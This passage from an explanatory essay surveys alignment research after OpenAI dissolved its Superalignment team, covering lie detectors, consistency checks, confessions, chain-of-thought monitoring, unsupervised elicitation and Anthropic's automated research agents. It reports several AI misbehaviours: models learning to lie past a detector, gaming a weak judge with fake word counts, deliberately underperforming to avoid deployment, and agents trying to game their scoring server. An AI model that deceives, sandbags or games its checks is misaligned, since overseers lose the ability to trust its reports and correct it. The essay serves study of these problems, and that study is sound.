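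Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a related arrangement with a dataset they built of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems, and the assistant either admits an incident recorded in its instructions or denies it. They trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity, using correct labels for 5% of the data. They then simulated raters who preferred the lie unless the detector flagged it, and trained models on those preferences.

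Some models became honest, and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies, training kept the model close to its starting point, and the model had less freedom to explore new replies. So training against a measure of honesty does not always make the measure useless. But the conditions were favourable. Every lie contradicted something in the conversation, the detector had learned from correct labels, and the models had already received some training in honesty. Cundy and Gleave note that the incentive to lie remains, since an undetected lie still earns the most reward.

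*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to hallucinations, the false claims that models invent. Its method trains probes on a model's internal features to imitate a resource-intensive grader, then rewards the model for retracting or correcting its hallucinations. Checking then takes fewer resources, but the probes still learn from the grader's judgments, and no such grader exists for questions that nobody can check.

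### Consistency checks

Leike was wary of the "leap of faith" that relying on generalization alone requires. He wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, which would make it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He suggested using weak-to-strong training to check models aligned by other methods, or checking the results of that training with methods people trust more.

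Leike's broader answer is to check a model's claims for consistency in as many ways as possible. Trainers could ask copies that cannot communicate the same question in different forms, and compare the model's answer to a large problem with its answers to the parts. They could also check its claims against those of a copy trained on human labels, the laws of logic and probability, and what researchers can learn from its internals. A model that passes every check either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each check makes lying harder, so Leike wants enough of them that a successful lie would take more ability than the best models have.

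The argument is strong against a model that has to invent each lie separately. If every check had an independent 1% chance of exposing a false claim, 300 checks would expose it about 95% of the time. But the checks are unlikely to be independent. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake because they learned from the same data and labels. A human simulator also has less to invent, because it can base its answers on what people already believe. Where those beliefs are consistent, its answers will agree with one another even when they are false. Reading the model's internals is the check most likely to expose a human simulator, since the other checks compare the model's answers or actions.

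In their one small test of consistency, Burns and colleagues had student models rephrase the questions and trained them to give the same answer to both versions. This did not improve accuracy on the language datasets they tried.

With more checks, a model needs more ability to lie successfully, but it could still do so. Leike's essay gives no way to measure how much ability a model would need to get past a given set of checks, or how much it has if it might be hiding some. Checks that work on one model also may not work on a more capable successor.

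## What became of the research after OpenAI dissolved the team?

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year schedule. On Tuesday 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. Leike gave his reasons on X on Friday 17 May, which some articles mistakenly give as the date he resigned. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported that day that the team had been dissolved, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

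### The dispute over computing power

Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who all said that the team never got close to the promised 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

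The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts may be true, since an early shortage could have got worse later.

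The pledge was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future, more powerful models safe.

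### Where the people went

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman had also left by August 2024. The three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, Leike, Schulman and Wu, were now all gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety remained. He said some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

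Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and Burns and Kirchner have also published from there. Much of the later work on weak-to-strong generalization has therefore come from Anthropic. OpenAI had also announced a $10 million grants program alongside the 2023 paper to encourage such work by outside researchers.

### Confessions

OpenAI returned to the problem of honesty in December 2025 with a method it calls confessions. After a model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

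OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes tests of a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher.

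The judge that scores confessions has no correct answers to compare them with. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Gabriel Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on average. Lying in the confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, but the model can instead show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

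They tested the idea with a judge weaker than the model being trained. The task required sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more of these failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

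Like the 2023 experiments, confession training uses a weak supervisor to train a stronger model, and Manas Joglekar worked on both projects. But the two methods work for different reasons. Weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to succeed where its supervisor makes mistakes. Confessions help because the judge can verify a fault once the model has pointed it out, which is closer to scalable oversight. If the judge still could not recognise the fault, a true confession would have no advantage over a false one.

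Confessions also cover only what the model did, and mostly whether it followed instructions. When a confession misses a failure, it is usually because the model did not realise it had made a mistake, so the confession is honest but inaccurate. On one test, confessions seemed to get worse with training. The instructions said that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It often admitted giving wrong answers without explicitly saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these confessions borderline cases. They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what they did not think to ask.

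OpenAI relied more heavily on reading what models write while they reason. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, discusses this in *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to a report on the essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's main bet had been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in that reasoning. The site reports that OpenAI can now rely on this monitoring less than before, and that Pachocki says there is still no satisfactory theory of how models generalize. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) listed fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, much the same approach Altman and Brockman had described in 2024.

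### Training without a supervisor

At Anthropic, Burns and Leike helped develop a method that drops the weak supervisor. Burns had worked on this idea as a doctoral student, when he helped develop CCS, a method that looks for a model's knowledge of what is true using only the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS did much worse than training on correct labels, and critics pointed out that many features other than truth satisfy such a rule.

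Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. They start with a set of unlabelled claims and search for the labels, true or false, that give the highest score on this measure:

score = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when a base model can confidently predict each label from all the others. It is calculated by adding up the log probabilities of the labels, each conditional on the rest. The weight *α* sets how much mutual predictability matters relative to avoiding contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. For example, if a model has a concept of harmlessness, labeling "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes it more likely to predict "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and vice versa. Labels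 that follow the concept therefore score well.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and works through the data one claim at a time. The base model picks the most likely label for a claim, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, though less and less often, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then finetune the model on the resulting labels.

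| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K (checking solutions to maths problems) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The results were so close to those from training on correct labels that the researchers first suspected a mistake, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code. People scored only 60% on the blog task, so the method brought out an ability that exceeds theirs. In a larger trial, the researchers used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

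TruthfulQA is the most relevant task because many people get its questions wrong. A model that labelled claims by popular belief would have done badly on it, so the result is evidence against the simplest kind of human simulator. The result does not rule out a model that says what a well-informed person would say, since the correct answers have been published.

Trainers also cannot use the method to specify which concept they want the model to apply. The researchers demonstrated this with a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. If truth and informed human opinion are both prominent, the score does not favour truth where the two differ. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check that a model has understood a concept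 as intended, and suggest using scalable oversight to do so.

### Agents that look for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to automate weak-to-strong research, which Leike and Kirchner co-wrote with others. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times as large. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best.

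Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, and they shared results and code. Whenever an agent submitted a student's predictions, a server returned the PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five more days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, reused CCS, which searches the strong model's internal activity for a direction that might separate true from false, without using labels. CCS does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the strong model mainly on the examples where CCS and the weak labels agree. The weak labels help to identify a concept the strong model already has, as the OpenAI researchers had hoped in the 2023 paper.

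The agents' methods did not all carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, where it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical post as one with a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how reliable each weak label is, combines the label with the strong model's prediction, and trains the student on the result. On Anthropic's data, the strong model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that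 they asked for those predictions too crudely. The method that reached a PGR of 0.97 has not been tested at that scale.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the attempts it found.

A more basic limit would remain even if no agent had cheated. The agents never saw the correct labels, but the server used them to score each submission, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. The correct labels therefore guided the choice of method, although they did not train the student directly. No such score exists for claims that nobody can check. People could develop a method on checkable questions and then apply it to uncheckable ones, but they would have no way to confirm that it still worked, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show that it may not. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually find a method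 that works across many fields, and that people could use it to train agents to judge research that is harder to measure.

### Reducing deception

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. One was deception, which they define as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false, and this is dishonesty in the strict sense. The agents worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours, mostly on small open models, and tried to raise scores on several public tests at once. A method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

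The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The lowest figures were for sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief (26%), concealing uncertainty (39%) and hallucination (40%). All three affect whether people can believe what a model tells them. For all ten behaviours, the best methods also helped on a test the agents had not seen and on larger models.

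Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85% for deception over several runs, while the proposals of six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the 85% uses the best of many attempts in each run, while the 20% includes all six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

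In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 put together about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comes close to the plan's idea of each system aligning a slightly better successor. However, the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. An automated audit also scored every attempt, so Sonnet 5 did not have to rely on its own judgement of what was right.

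Chen and colleagues chose these problems because tests for them exist. They class eliciting latent knowledge, by contrast, as hard to supervise, and cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because people's flawed judgement would let errors through. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents did the first two after people had done the conceptual part by choosing the tests.

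### Leike's view in 2026

In January 2026, before either of these studies appeared, Leike reviewed progress in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that he had been "getting pretty nervous" early in 2025, when several new models cheated on tests or lied often, but that by the end of the year he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models had improved markedly on this measure within six months, and OpenAI's and Google's had improved too.

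He did not think this settled the problem the Superalignment team had set out to solve. Alignment was still "on easy mode", he wrote, because people could read and understand what models produced. Once they couldn't, training would be like improving a score on a test that nobody could look at or fully trust. Oversight research had made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, and his best guess was that the tasks of this kind for which Anthropic has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to add. But he thought automated research could start without a solution, on problems where progress is measurable, and he listed weak-to-strong generalization as one of them.

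Others accept the good news about current models but worry more about future ones. Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but said he was still very worried about later models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

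A reader's comment under Leike's essay challenges his case for automated research more directly. The commenter argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to notice them. The commenter adds that checking only the tasks that call for judgement would not help, because even routine coding involves dozens of small judgements, such as which results to plot and report.

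Anthropic's studies give this objection some support. In April, agents without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods agents proposed to reduce sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents with similar ideas do not necessarily make the same errors. In both studies, an outside score could also show when an idea had failed, but research on questions whose answers can't be checked would have no such score.
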